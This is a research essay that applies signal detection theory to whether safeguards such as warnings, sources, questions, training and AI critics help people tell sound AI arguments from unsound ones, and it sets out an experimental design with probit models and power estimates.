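A warning that an AI often goes wrong on a particular topic can raise d′ without making readers better at judging the arguments themselves. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of sound arguments and 50% of unsound ones, and the AI often goes wrong on tax law, so half of its unsound arguments but only a tenth of its sound ones are about tax. After the warning, the reader raises their cut-off by one standard deviation for tax arguments and keeps it the same for the rest. They now accept 76% of sound arguments and 33% of unsound ones, and d′ rises from 0.84 to 1.16. Yet d′ is still 0.84 within the tax arguments and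 within the rest. The reader is using the topic as a clue, much as people use a news outlet's reputation, which is useful as long as the AI keeps failing on the same topics.

People may also need encouragement to accept AI answers. In the hotel review dataset that Berger and colleagues analysed, people working alone identified fake reviews only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers did about 7 points worse than the confirmation tree. Another group, who also learned how accurate the AI was, did 6 points better than the tree, a gap of nearly 13 points between the groups. Most of that gain must have come from accepting more correct answers, since the AI was wrong on only 13% of the reviews. Like a general warning, the accuracy figure did not show which answers were wrong.

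### Explanations and sources

Berger and colleagues also analysed 16 conditions in which the AI explained its judgments, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The explanations mostly highlighted influential words, marked areas of an image or showed similar examples. Compared with plain advice, they had no clear pattern of effects on d′ or c. Skin specialists, for instance, were no more accurate when the advice was explained than when it was not.

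Highlighted words are very different from an argument in prose. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues that is closer to ordinary chatbot use. In it, a language model answered factual questions with or without explanations and sources. Explanations could increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, which is a lower c. The AI judges studied by Cai and colleagues responded to plausible explanations in the same way. Sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers.

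Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If so, sources should help people reject wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, which would raise d′. The reduced reliance on incorrect answers is consistent with this, but it would also occur if people became warier of every answer that came with a link.

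Sources help people catch errors only if people open them. In a small pilot study, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 21 people three AI recommendations each. One contained a factual error that contradicted the recommendation's own source, and another broke a requirement the person had been given. Six people noticed the broken requirement, and only one noticed the factual error. Someone reading an argument with a false premise is in much the same position as the people who missed the factual error.

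### AI that asks questions

In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of having an assistant ask questions before it answers. Each of 180 people made three everyday decisions, such as choosing a car or planning a trip to New York. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Every participant received one recommendation that met all the stated requirements and two that each broke one requirement. For example, the assistant might ask someone who needed a smart lock installed within a week whether they wanted to install it themselves. The flawed recommendation matched their choice, but the lock would take two weeks to arrive.

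The researchers recorded whether people said they would use the recommendation unchanged. The table gives d′ and c calculated from the acceptance rates.

| | Recommendations without a flaw accepted | Recommendations with a flaw accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 0.66 | −0.38 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both kinds of recommendation and hardly changed how well they told the two apart. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, although their general trust in the assistant did not differ. They spent 55 seconds on average reading the recommendation, compared with 81 for the others.

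Part of the change in c may have been reasonable. When the assistant asked no questions, it chose at random between options that suited different tastes, so people had good reason to reject some recommendations that met every requirement. Recommendations based on their answers suited them better. That explains why people accepted more recommendations of both kinds, but not why they overlooked a delivery date that missed the deadline.

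People missed flaws more often in topics the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw in one of those topics and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere. They accepted 76% of flawless recommendations, which gives a d′ of 0.45 for flaws in topics the assistant had asked about and 0.88 for flaws elsewhere. People may have assumed that the assistant fully understood any topic it had asked about. Each person saw only three recommendations, so all of these values come from group averages.

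The assistant asked about preferences, not about the quality of its reasoning. A question such as "which premise would you doubt first?" prompts the reader to re-examine the argument and might have the opposite effect. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which questions designed to prompt reasoning improved people's discernment of flawed claims. Designers can't assume that asking questions will make an assistant's users more careful.

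### Training

The *Bad News* game and similar inoculation lessons teach people about false news, and they have produced conflicting results on d′ and c. Training in logical fallacies is closer to what a reader of AI arguments needs. Shi and colleagues built a fallacy tutor that discusses a flawed argument with a learner who defends it. At each turn, the tutor asks for evidence if the learner's defence lacks it, or challenges the hidden assumption if nothing connects the evidence to the claim. It offers a counterargument only once the learner has made a complete argument.

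The researchers took their examples from US presidential debates. Twenty people used the tutor and rated it above ordinary language models. Their ratings do not measure whether they became better at telling fallacious arguments from sound ones. A learner who has spent an hour finding fallacies might well start to see them in sound arguments too.

A study of how well people recognise AI-generated images shows how to check whether training improves discrimination or only makes people reject more. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a 30-minute session that taught this skill to 32 US government analysts. Each analyst judged 40 images before the session and 40 others after it. Their sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36 (p = .003). They also became slightly readier to call any image AI-generated, but this change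 of 0.12 in response bias (c) was not statistically significant (p = .23). In earlier research, training improved people's detection of fake faces by nearly 20 points but made them 5 points less accurate on real ones.

The paper's accuracy figures are less reliable than its d′ and c results. Half of the analysts started with image set A and the other half with set B, and the reported gain of 9 points is the difference between the two groups' changes in accuracy. Any effect of training raises both changes equally, so it cancels out and leaves only the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two changes instead gives a gain of 5 to 6 points (about 8 on AI-generated images and 3 on real ones). The d′ and c results don't have this problem because the researchers averaged over both groups when calculating them. However, there was no untrained group, so some of the gain could come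 from practice.

### A second AI as critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a judge, using AI models in all the roles. One model proposed an answer to a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for it. A second model, the critic, responded with whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge received only the proposer's answer and argument.

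The critic helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers than under consultancy and rejected correct answers about as often. For example, if a judge accepted 80% of correct answers and its acceptance of wrong ones fell from 50% to 42%, its d′ would rise from 0.84 to 1.04 and its c from −0.42 to −0.32. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

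In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and it did not help the judge. The judge also checked the proposed answer much less often after reading a critique. It took the critic's disagreement as evidence in itself, whereas the judges in the successful combinations treated it as a claim to check. With only five combinations, it is hard to know which of these differences mattered.

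Elasky and colleagues cite research in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, though the critics sometimes invented problems. They also point out that debate has helped most when the judge could not see the text that a question was about, because the debaters presented evidence from it. Debate helped less when the judge could read the text. Readers of a philosophical argument can usually see all the premises and steps already, so debate may help less there too.

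One of the datasets used by Berger and colleagues comes from a 2024 experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, in which people judged 40 political headlines with the help of fact-checks written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT called 90% of the false headlines false, but it also called 20% of the true headlines false and was unsure about another 65%. Someone who doubted only the headlines that ChatGPT called false would have had a d′ of 2.1. Someone who also doubted the headlines it was unsure about would have accepted just 15% of the true ones. The original paper's title says that such fact-checks "can decrease headline discernment". The model is now old, but a newer critic that raises vague doubts about sound arguments could have the same effect.

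Even when a critic helps, a higher d′ doesn't mean that the reader is reasoning better. Suppose that a reader with a d′ of 0.84 uses a critic with a d′ of 2. If the reader copies the critic's verdict every time, without reading the argument, their own d′ becomes 2. If they combine their impression with the critic's as well as possible, and the two make independent errors, their d′ is:

√(0.84² + 2²) = 2.17

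The careful reader beats the copier by only 0.17, a difference most experiments would be too small to detect. A test in which the critic is always present would give nearly the same result for both, so it would not show that the copier does badly whenever the critic is wrong or missing.

The same formula gives a combined d′ of 1.19 for a reader and a critic who each have a d′ of 0.84. So in principle, even a critic no better than the reader can improve the reader's discrimination. Elasky and colleagues found no gain in such cases, which suggests that the critic and judge made similar mistakes, or that the judge did not combine its own view with the critic's.

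### When the AI is no longer there

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, measured people's judgment with an AI's help and then without it. Sixty-seven people completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session they judged whether four news items, each a picture with a headline, were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

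People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. Most of the gain probably came from deferring to it. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations where they started out wrong, and kept it in 99% of those where they started out right. At those rates, someone who was right 70% of the time alone would be right 93% of the time after the conversation. The researchers had also removed the six of the 55 items that the AI got wrong, so trusting it never lowered participants' scores.

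The benefit did not carry over to new items. After talking to the chatbot in the final session, people judged new items 15.3 points less accurately than they had after talking to it in the first session. Their accuracy before talking to the chatbot in each session also fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but this could be due to chance (p = .127).

Rani and colleagues report accuracy, not d′ and c, but they analyse real and fake items separately, so we can work out which way d′ and c changed. Over the four weeks, accuracy fell by about 26 points on new fake items and by only about 3 on real ones. If a hit is accepting a real item, F rose a great deal and H hardly moved, so both d′ and c fell, which means people became worse at telling the items apart and readier to believe them. For example, a person who began by accepting 70% of real items and 30% of fake ones would end up accepting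 67% and 56%. Their d′ would fall from 1.05 to 0.29 and their c from 0 to −0.30.

It isn't clear that the chatbot caused this, because the study had no control group that judged the same items without an AI. The final items came at the end of a 40-minute session, and the researchers mention both tiredness and dependence on the chatbot as possible causes. Since performance partly recovered between sessions, a lasting loss of skill seems less likely than a temporary one. But the study gives no evidence that four weeks of correction by an accurate AI taught people to judge for themselves.

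The chatbot's conversational style may have affected people's judgment. In an exploratory analysis of fake items, accuracy before the AI's help was higher where the chatbot had asked guiding questions (r = 0.46) and lower where it had given away the answer at the start (r = −0.31). During the conversations, guiding questions instead had a weak negative correlation with accuracy (r = −0.18). A style associated with better unaided judgment may therefore look worse in a test that measures people only while the AI is helping them. These correlations could easily be misleading, because the researchers examined 21 conversational strategies labelled by an AI model, and a chatbot may ask more questions of people who already reason well.

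## When is rejecting more AI arguments the right response?

A warning that only makes readers stricter can still help them if they were accepting too many arguments. Signal detection theory gives a formula for how strict a reader should be, based on the share of the arguments they meet that are unsound (the base rate) and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

### The best cut-off

Accepting an argument does harm only if it is unsound, and rejecting it does harm only if it is sound. So when an argument seems convincing to some degree x, the reader should accept it if

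P(sound given x) × cost of rejecting a sound argument > P(unsound given x) × cost of accepting an unsound one

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the argument is sound equal the odds before reading it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the sound curve at x divided by the height of the unsound curve. Rearranging gives the rule that the reader should accept when

likelihood ratio > [P(unsound) / P(sound)] × [cost of accepting an unsound argument / cost of rejecting a sound one]

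The right-hand side is the best value of β, or β*. Since the natural logarithm of β equals c multiplied by d′, the best criterion is

c* = ln(β*) / d′

If 20% of the arguments are unsound, a reader with a d′ of 1 who thinks both mistakes are equally bad has a β* of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and a c* of −1.39. This reader should accept 97% of sound arguments and 81% of unsound ones. If 80% of the arguments are unsound, c* is +1.39, and the same reader should accept only 19% of sound arguments and 3% of unsound ones.

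Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that the base rate and the severity of each kind of error have additive effects on the best cut-off, so they can cancel out. Landy's example is an airport baggage screener, who has reason to flag few bags because bombs are very rare, but reason to flag many because missing one could be disastrous. Similarly, if only 5% of an AI's arguments about drug doses are unsound but accepting one of those is 20 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, β* is 1.05 and the best cut-off is almost exactly neutral. Landy also cites evidence that people choose poor cut-offs when one kind of item is much rarer than the other.

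### Safeguards A and B at different base rates

Safeguard A made the reader in the earlier example stricter, and Safeguard B improved their discrimination. The table shows the share of all arguments the reader would misjudge at three base rates. The last two rows show the lowest share they could misjudge with the same d′ and the best possible cut-off.

| | 10% unsound | 50% unsound | 70% unsound |
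|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| Safeguard A | 37% | 34% | 32% |
| Safeguard B | 21% | 25% | 27% |
| d′ of 0.84, best cut-off | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| d′ of 1.37, best cut-off | 9% | 25% | 21% |

When 10% of the arguments are unsound, Safeguard A raises the error rate from 23% to 37%, because the reader rejects many more sound arguments and there are few unsound ones to catch. When 70% are unsound, it lowers the error rate from 41% to 32%. A reduces errors only when more than 47% of the arguments are unsound. If accepting an unsound argument is worse than rejecting a sound one, A is worth using at lower percentages too. At 10%, it is worth using only if accepting an unsound argument is at least eight times as bad.

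Safeguard B reduces errors at every base rate, but a well-placed cut-off can reduce them as much. When 70% of arguments are unsound, a reader with the original d′ and the best cut-off makes as few mistakes as the reader with Safeguard B. When 10% are unsound, the best cut-off is so lenient that the reader accepts nearly everything. Accepting every argument unread would give an error rate of 10%, which is lower than the rate with Safeguard B, but this policy is sensible only if accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one.

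The formula also gives the share of unsound arguments for which a reader's cut-off would be best. If accepting an unsound argument is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the reader without a safeguard is behaving as if 41% of the arguments were unsound, and with Safeguard A, as if 52% were.

### Arguments that the reader already doubts

The relevant base rate is how often the AI is wrong in the arguments a person has to decide about, which can differ greatly from its overall error rate. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was wrong in 23% of all cases, but in 38% of those where it disagreed with the person.

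When a person and an AI disagree, how often the AI is wrong also depends on how accurate the person is. People judging hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. If their errors were independent, the AI would be wrong in 13% of their disagreements. With book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so the AI would be wrong in 58% of disagreements. This is why Berger and colleagues find that a lenient cut-off is best when the AI is more accurate than the person, and a strict one when it is less accurate. A doctor could therefore be right to reject more of an AI's medical arguments than a patient should.

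With a d′ of 0.43 and a 38% chance that the AI is wrong, a c of about −1.1 would give the highest accuracy in these disagreements, but people's actual c was +0.63. At the best c, they would have settled 63% of the disagreements correctly instead of 52%, though always siding with the AI would have given 62%. A warning that made them more reluctant to side with the AI would have lowered their accuracy. However, the AI in these studies gave classifications or predictions, and people may be less reluctant when an AI offers a persuasive argument.

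### Is general scepticism harmful?

Seabrooke and colleagues argue that safeguards against misinformation should improve discrimination between true and false claims, because a safeguard that raises doubt about everything could do harm. It might make people less likely to believe that 5G towers cause COVID-19, but also less likely to believe that vaccines protect against serious illness. Most people see more true news than false, so such a safeguard would probably do more harm than good if widely used. There is also evidence that people already doubt true news slightly more than they believe false news, which strengthens this argument.

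The opposing view is that people accept AI arguments too readily, so making them more cautious would help. This fits Gawronski and colleagues' point that a low threshold for accepting claims can itself be the problem.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives some support to this view for AI. It examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which the AI got wrong. People who saw the AI's output adopted its wrong answers more often than not. Yet one form of help, called Top-2, raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, although the second gain could be due to chance. The average gain over all 122 questions was about 10 points. So these people may have been too trusting and still better off with the AI than without it.

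Neither position is right for every reader. Seabrooke and colleagues rely on a fact about news, and nobody has shown that most AI arguments are sound in the fields where people find them hardest to check. The opposing view needs evidence that readers' cut-offs are more lenient than c*. A high rate of accepting bad arguments doesn't show that, because even the best cut-off in the first example accepts 81% of unsound arguments when 20% of all arguments are unsound. To decide whether a particular group should be more cautious, researchers would need to know its hit and false-alarm rates, the costs of its mistakes, and how often the arguments it sees are unsound.

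### How often are current AI arguments unsound?

Research mathematics provides some of the clearest counts of sound and unsound AI arguments, because referees can check a proof. The First Proof project tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research, and *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes its first formal benchmark. Expert referees judged 6 of 10 proofs by one AI agent correct with at most minor revisions, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). GPT-5.5 Pro, asked once per problem, solved 4 of the 9 problems in the paper's comparison. The base rate of unsound proofs is therefore 40% for the agent, below the 47% break-even point, and 56% for GPT-5.5 Pro, above it. With Safeguard A, the reader in the example would make slightly more mistakes when judging the agent's proofs (35% instead of 32%) and fewer when judging GPT-5.5 Pro's (33% instead of 37%).

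Ten problems are too few to estimate the rate of flawed proofs precisely, and selecting the proofs differently can change that rate a lot. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) took the 39 solutions from the same benchmark, dropped those from one error-prone system, and kept only the proofs on which every referee agreed. Of the 16 that remained, 13 were flawed. This is a good set for testing proof checkers, but someone reading all the proofs would not find 81% of them flawed.

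Filtering can also make the base rate of unsound arguments much lower. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI and then human experts screened 700 mathematical conjectures listed as open. They classified 13 as addressed, of which five had apparently new solutions and eight had solutions already in the literature. If the AI had shown readers a claimed proof for every conjecture, nearly all of the proofs might have been wrong, but readers who saw only the 13 would have seen few wrong ones.

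Philosophy has no equivalent count of sound and unsound arguments. Cooper and colleagues define conceptual questions as those whose true answer isn't realistically accessible and that have no widely accepted method for finding it. The critiques in their dataset had an average overall rating of a little over 0.3 out of 1, but this average can't serve as a base rate for AI arguments because the dataset mixes human and AI critiques and includes some chosen for being hard to judge. Drucker and Mahowald's human judges rejected about two-thirds of Claude's counterexamples, which suggests a high base rate of bad ones on that task, though the judges often disagreed with each other.

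The rate also depends on how much background knowledge a judge applies. One text in the Cooper dataset argues that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. A critique objects that an act is wrong only if it makes a particular person worse off, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. The objection is fairly strong on its face, but weaker to someone who knows the standard arguments against that principle. The raters sometimes disagreed about how much of that background to assume.

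The share of an AI's justifications that fail under questioning is a poor estimate of how many are unsound, because a model can fail by rightly qualifying an overstated claim or pass by confidently defending a false premise. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), this share was below 5% for three models, between 7% and 12% for three others, and 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most failures came from hedging or qualifying a challenged claim, and only 2.1% of the scores were the lowest possible, given for contradicting or abandoning the original argument.

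### Suspending judgment

A reader who is unsure whether an argument is sound can also suspend judgment, but this has drawbacks too, such as the time it takes to check a premise or the harm from delaying a decision. Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to each kind of mistake and 0.25 to suspending judgment. The reader should then accept an argument if it is more than 75% likely to be sound, reject it if it is less than 25% likely, and otherwise suspend judgment. Suspending judgment is never worthwhile if its loss is 0.5 or more.

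This rule gives the reader two cut-offs, which for a d′ of 1 are 1.10 standard deviations either side of the midpoint. A reader with that d′ suspends judgment on 67% of the arguments and misjudges 5.5%, compared with the 31% they would misjudge if they had to accept or reject each one. A reader with a d′ of 2 suspends judgment on only 27% and misjudges about 6%. When readers can suspend judgment, better discrimination mainly lets them reach a verdict more often.

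In a test that allows only "accept" or "reject", people who would rather suspend judgment may choose "reject". If the reader with a d′ of 1 did this, they would have a c of +1.10 and seem strongly biased against AI arguments, even though they treat sound and unsound ones evenhandedly.

Suspending judgment makes sense in mathematics because further checking can often settle whether a proof is correct. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified at the time. A reader of an unverified manuscript could reasonably wait for a formal check or a specialist's report before judging it. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an earlier proof attempt that was first thought likely to be correct, but that OpenAI reassessed after experts and others criticised it.

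### What does a mistake in philosophy cost?

In philosophy, a reader may never learn the right answer, since, as Cooper and colleagues note, few of the big debates have been settled. It is also hard to judge how bad each kind of mistake would be, because that can depend on the question the argument is about. Suppose an AI argues that it is wrong to buy factory-farmed chicken. If the argument is sound, the harm done by rejecting it depends on how much the suffering of chickens matters. But the argument is meant to establish that, so the reader would have to settle much of the question before choosing a cut-off.

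The best c depends heavily on which error is worse. If 30% of the AI arguments are unsound, the reader's d′ is 1, and rejecting a sound argument is ten times as bad as accepting an unsound one, the best c is −3.15, and the reader should accept almost every argument. If accepting an unsound argument is instead ten times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best c is +1.46, and the reader should reject most of them.

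The consequences of a mistake can also justify different cut-offs for different conclusions. It may be sensible to demand more from an argument for giving away one's savings than from an argument about whether numbers are sets. But a person might also demand more because they selfishly want to keep their savings, and c would be the same for either reason. What Gawronski and colleagues call myside bias could therefore be partly a reasonable response to the stakes.

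Suspending judgment doesn't always avoid the choice between accepting and rejecting an argument. Someone who is undecided about an argument against factory farming still has to choose what to eat, and if they buy factory-farmed chicken, they are acting as though they had rejected the argument. Being undecided about whether numbers are sets doesn't force a choice like this.

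## How should a safeguard be tested so that the two effects can be told apart?

Seabrooke and colleagues list 14 experiments on the game *Bad News*. Eight of them had no control group, and none had both a control group and different, counterbalanced headlines before and after the game. So practice might explain some of the reported gains, and an easier second set of headlines might explain the gain in the Indian study.

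A better experiment could test a safeguard that shows three guiding questions under each AI argument, beginning with "which premise would you doubt first?"

### Three groups

The researchers randomly assign each reader to one of three groups. One group sees the guiding questions. A placebo group sees three questions of the same length that are unrelated to the argument's quality, such as "who might find this topic interesting?" The last group sees only the arguments.

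The test needs placebo questions because any added question makes people spend longer on the page. If the guiding questions and the placebo questions raise d′ equally, the gain probably comes from slowing down, and a designer could get the same gain with a timer. Comparing the guiding-question group with the group that gets no questions shows what adding the safeguard to an ordinary chatbot would do.

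For a safeguard used in advance, such as a lesson on fallacies, the placebo could be a lesson of the same length on another topic. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a protocol for studying what people keep from AI help with fact-checking, adds a group that practises the task without AI. People who used the AI might later do better than those who did an unrelated activity but worse than those who practised alone.

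The analysis should include every reader in the group they were assigned to, even those who ignored the questions. Dropping those readers would leave only the more careful ones in the safeguard group, while the other groups would still include all their readers.

### Two versions of every argument

The researchers write arguments on 80 topics, each in a sound and an unsound version, and experts check the labels. No reader sees both versions of an argument, because comparing them would reveal the flaw.

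Nahar and colleagues used a layout that can be adapted for this. They divided their 48 news articles into three groups of 16 and showed each person two of the groups. The resulting sets came in pairs with the same articles, but an article with a fallacious comment in one set had a sound comment in the other. The 80 topics can similarly be split into two sets of 40, one for each of two sessions. Half of the readers start with one set and half with the other, and within each half, some readers see the sound version of a topic while others see the unsound version. Every text then appears about equally often in every group and session, so an unusually believable topic raises H and F alike.

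Readers accept or reject each argument and then rate their confidence from 1 to 4. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues (2023) used this format with 500 people and 140 headlines in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*. The instructions should define "sound" and tell readers to accept an argument only if they think it is sound. All readers should be told the same thing about how many arguments are unsound, because their expectations affect their cut-off for accepting one. The test can show whether a safeguard makes readers stricter, but not whether they are too strict for the arguments they meet elsewhere, because half of the test arguments are unsound and the share elsewhere may differ.

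### A second session without the safeguard

A week later, the readers return and judge the other set of 40 topics, and nobody sees any questions. Trattner's protocol calls for a test without the AI tool, on new claims and after a delay. With old claims, the test might only measure whether people remember the answers, and without a delay, it might pick up an effect that soon fades. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a follow-up straight after the task that asked about the same material, so it describes its gains as "carry over" and not as learning.

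Losing an aid can also make people give up sooner. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 85 people worked on reading problems with an AI and 83 worked without one. On the last three problems, when nobody had the AI, the AI group solved 76% on average and the other group 89%. The AI group also skipped more problems. Researchers should therefore record skipped arguments separately, because counting them as rejections would make readers who have lost interest look strict.

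The main comparison in the second session is between the groups, because comparing each reader's two sessions would mix the effect of losing the safeguard with the effects of practice and time. To measure what people lose when a tool is taken away, Trattner proposes randomly giving it to some people and withholding it from the rest at the same point in the study. The researchers should also report how many readers in each group didn't return for the second session, since the guiding questions may put off less patient readers.

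### The probit model

A single regression model gives both effects. The chance that a reader accepts an argument is

P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1·S + b2·G + b3·S·G)

S is +½ for a sound argument and −½ for an unsound one, and G is 1 with the safeguard and 0 without it. A second variable like G marks the placebo group. This is a probit model because it uses Φ, the inverse of z.

Without the safeguard, z(H) is b0 + ½b1 and z(F) is b0 − ½b1. The difference between them is b1, so b1 is d′. Their average is b0, so b0 is −c. With the safeguard, the same steps give a d′ of b1 + b3 and a c of −(b0 + b2). So b3 is the change in d′, and −b2 is the change in c. For the two invented safeguards, the coefficients are:

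| | b0 | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard A (stricter readers) | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.52 | 0 |
| Safeguard B (better discrimination) | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.26 | +0.52 |

The meaning of b2 depends on how S is coded. *The effects of communicating illness diagnostic and treatment information*, a study of people's expectations of antibiotics, codes S as 1 and 0 instead of +½ and −½, so it measures the criterion from the peak of the "noise" curve, which here would be the curve for unsound arguments. With that coding, b2 is the change in z(F) alone, which is −0.52 for both safeguards. A researcher who mistook this for the change in c would conclude that A and B made readers equally strict.

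*How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* uses the ±½ coding and shows, as a check, that the model without the terms for individual participants gives the same values of d′ and c as a calculation by hand. It also runs the whole analysis on simulated data first, which shows whether the model can recover effects of known size.

The model can also use the confidence ratings. An ordinal probit model estimates a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring points on the combined eight-point scale. *Metacognition for Spelling in Higher Education Students with Dyslexia* applied such a model to students' ratings of whether words were spelled correctly. A general difference between students with and without dyslexia meant that they used different criteria, while a difference that depended on whether the word was misspelled meant that one group was better at finding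 errors.

### Readers and arguments that differ

Readers differ in d′ and c, and some sound arguments are more convincing than others. The full model allows for this with random effects, which are individual deviations from the average. It assumes that each kind of deviation follows a bell curve. For reader i and argument j:

P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1·S + b2·G + b3·S·G + uᵢ + vᵢ·S + wⱼ + xⱼ·G)

The term uᵢ is the reader's general readiness to accept arguments, and vᵢ is how far the reader's d′ lies from the average. Similarly, wⱼ is how convincing the argument is compared with others of its kind, and xⱼ is how much more or less the safeguard affects that argument than others. The analysis doesn't require a correction for extreme rates when a reader accepts all 20 sound arguments, because the model estimates that reader's d′ partly from the other readers' answers.

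An analysis that left out uᵢ and vᵢ would pool the answers as if one person had given them all, and would usually underestimate d′. If c varies between readers along a bell curve with a standard deviation of s, and they all have the same d′, then

pooled d′ = d′ / √(1 + s²)

Pooling readers' answers widens the two curves, because it adds the spread in readers' cut-offs (s). The peaks stay the same distance apart, but d′ is that distance divided by the curves' width, so it falls. If the true d′ is 0.84, the pooled d′ is 0.75 when s is 0.5, and 0.60 when readers respond unevenly to a warning and s rises to 1.

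Researchers often leave out the terms for items, wⱼ and xⱼ. For example, the plan in *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* has random effects for participants but none for headlines. Without the item terms, the results apply only to the arguments in the test. This matters because guiding questions might help readers a great deal with one argument about inheritance tax and hardly at all with another.

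### Order and fatigue

Each reader should see the arguments in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't affect the same arguments every time. Nahar and colleagues' participants took a median of 26 minutes to judge 32 short comments and answer some other questions. At that pace, 40 arguments would take over half an hour, and AI arguments are often longer than news comments.

The model can include an argument's position in the session, T, which runs from −½ for the first to +½ for the last. The coefficient of T shows whether readers become more lenient as they go on, and that of S·T shows whether their d′ changes. The coefficient of S·G·T shows whether the safeguard's effect on d′ grows or fades. The effect of guiding questions may fade because they take effort. If they raised d′ by 0.3 in the first half of a session and lowered it by 0.3 in the second, b3 would be close to zero.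 The coefficient of G·T shows whether the safeguard's effect on c grows or fades, as it would fade if readers stopped noticing a warning.

### How many readers?

The variance of z(H) is approximately H(1 − H) / (n × h²), where n is the number of sound arguments a reader judges and h is the height of the bell curve at z(H). The same formula works for z(F). With 20 arguments of each kind, an H of 80% and an F of 50%, the variances are 0.102 and 0.079. The standard error of one reader's d′ is the square root of their sum, or 0.425. A reader whose true d′ is 0.84 could easily score 0.4 or 1.3.

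Readers also really do differ. If their true d′ has a standard deviation of 0.4, their scores will have one of √(0.425² + 0.4²) = 0.584. To detect a gain of 0.2 with 80% power (an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the gain is real), each group needs

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.584² / 0.2² ≈ 134 readers

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Each group would need about 535 readers to detect a gain of 0.1. The table shows what happens if readers judge more or fewer arguments.

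| Arguments per reader, half unsound | Standard error of one reader's d′ | Readers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.601 | 205 |
| 40 | 0.425 | 134 |
| 80 | 0.301 | 99 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 63 |

Doubling the test from 40 arguments to 80 saves only 35 readers per group, and tired readers could cancel out that benefit.

These numbers assume that the safeguard works equally well on every argument. If its effect varies between arguments with a standard deviation of 0.3, and all readers judge the same 40, even an unlimited number of readers gives only a 56% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2. The design with 80 topics, which spreads 160 texts over different readers in the first session, would reach 80% power with about 240 readers per group. Nobody knows how much the effects of safeguards vary between arguments, so a pilot study would have to estimate this.

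### What a null result means

If b3 is not significantly different from zero, the safeguard may have no effect, or the study may have been too small to detect one. Trattner makes this point about delayed tests, where a nonsignificant difference doesn't show that two groups ended up with the same skill.

An equivalence test can show that any effect is too small to matter. The researchers choose the smallest change in d′ they would care about, say 0.2, and calculate the 90% confidence interval for b3. If the whole interval lies between −0.2 and +0.2, they can conclude that the safeguard changes d′ by less than 0.2. With 134 readers per group, an estimated gain of 0.03 has an interval from −0.09 to +0.15, which is within those limits. With 30 readers per group, the same estimate has an interval from −0.22 to +0.28, so the result is inconclusive. If the safeguard has no effect, a study needs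 about 146 readers per group for an 80% chance of passing this test.

A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The result depends on how large the alternative hypothesis says effects typically are. For the estimate of 0.03 with 134 readers per group, the data favour no effect by about 2.8 to 1 if the alternative is that effects are typically around 0.2 in either direction (a bell curve with that standard deviation). If the alternative is that effects are typically around 1, the data favour no effect by about 13 to 1, because such a small estimate is less likely when effects are typically large. On the scale that Dobbs and colleagues use, a ratio between 1 and 3 is "anecdotal" and one between 10 and 30 is strong. Few safeguards are likely to change d′ by 1, so the ratio of 2.8 to 1 is the fairer result here.

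### Four patterns of results

In the table, "flat" means that an equivalence test has ruled out a change large enough to matter.

| | c flat | c up |
|---|---|---|
| **d′ up** | Readers judge arguments better and are no stricter overall. | Readers judge better and are also stricter. |
| **d′ flat** | The safeguard makes no useful difference to these readers on these arguments. | Readers reject more arguments of both kinds and are no better at telling them apart. |

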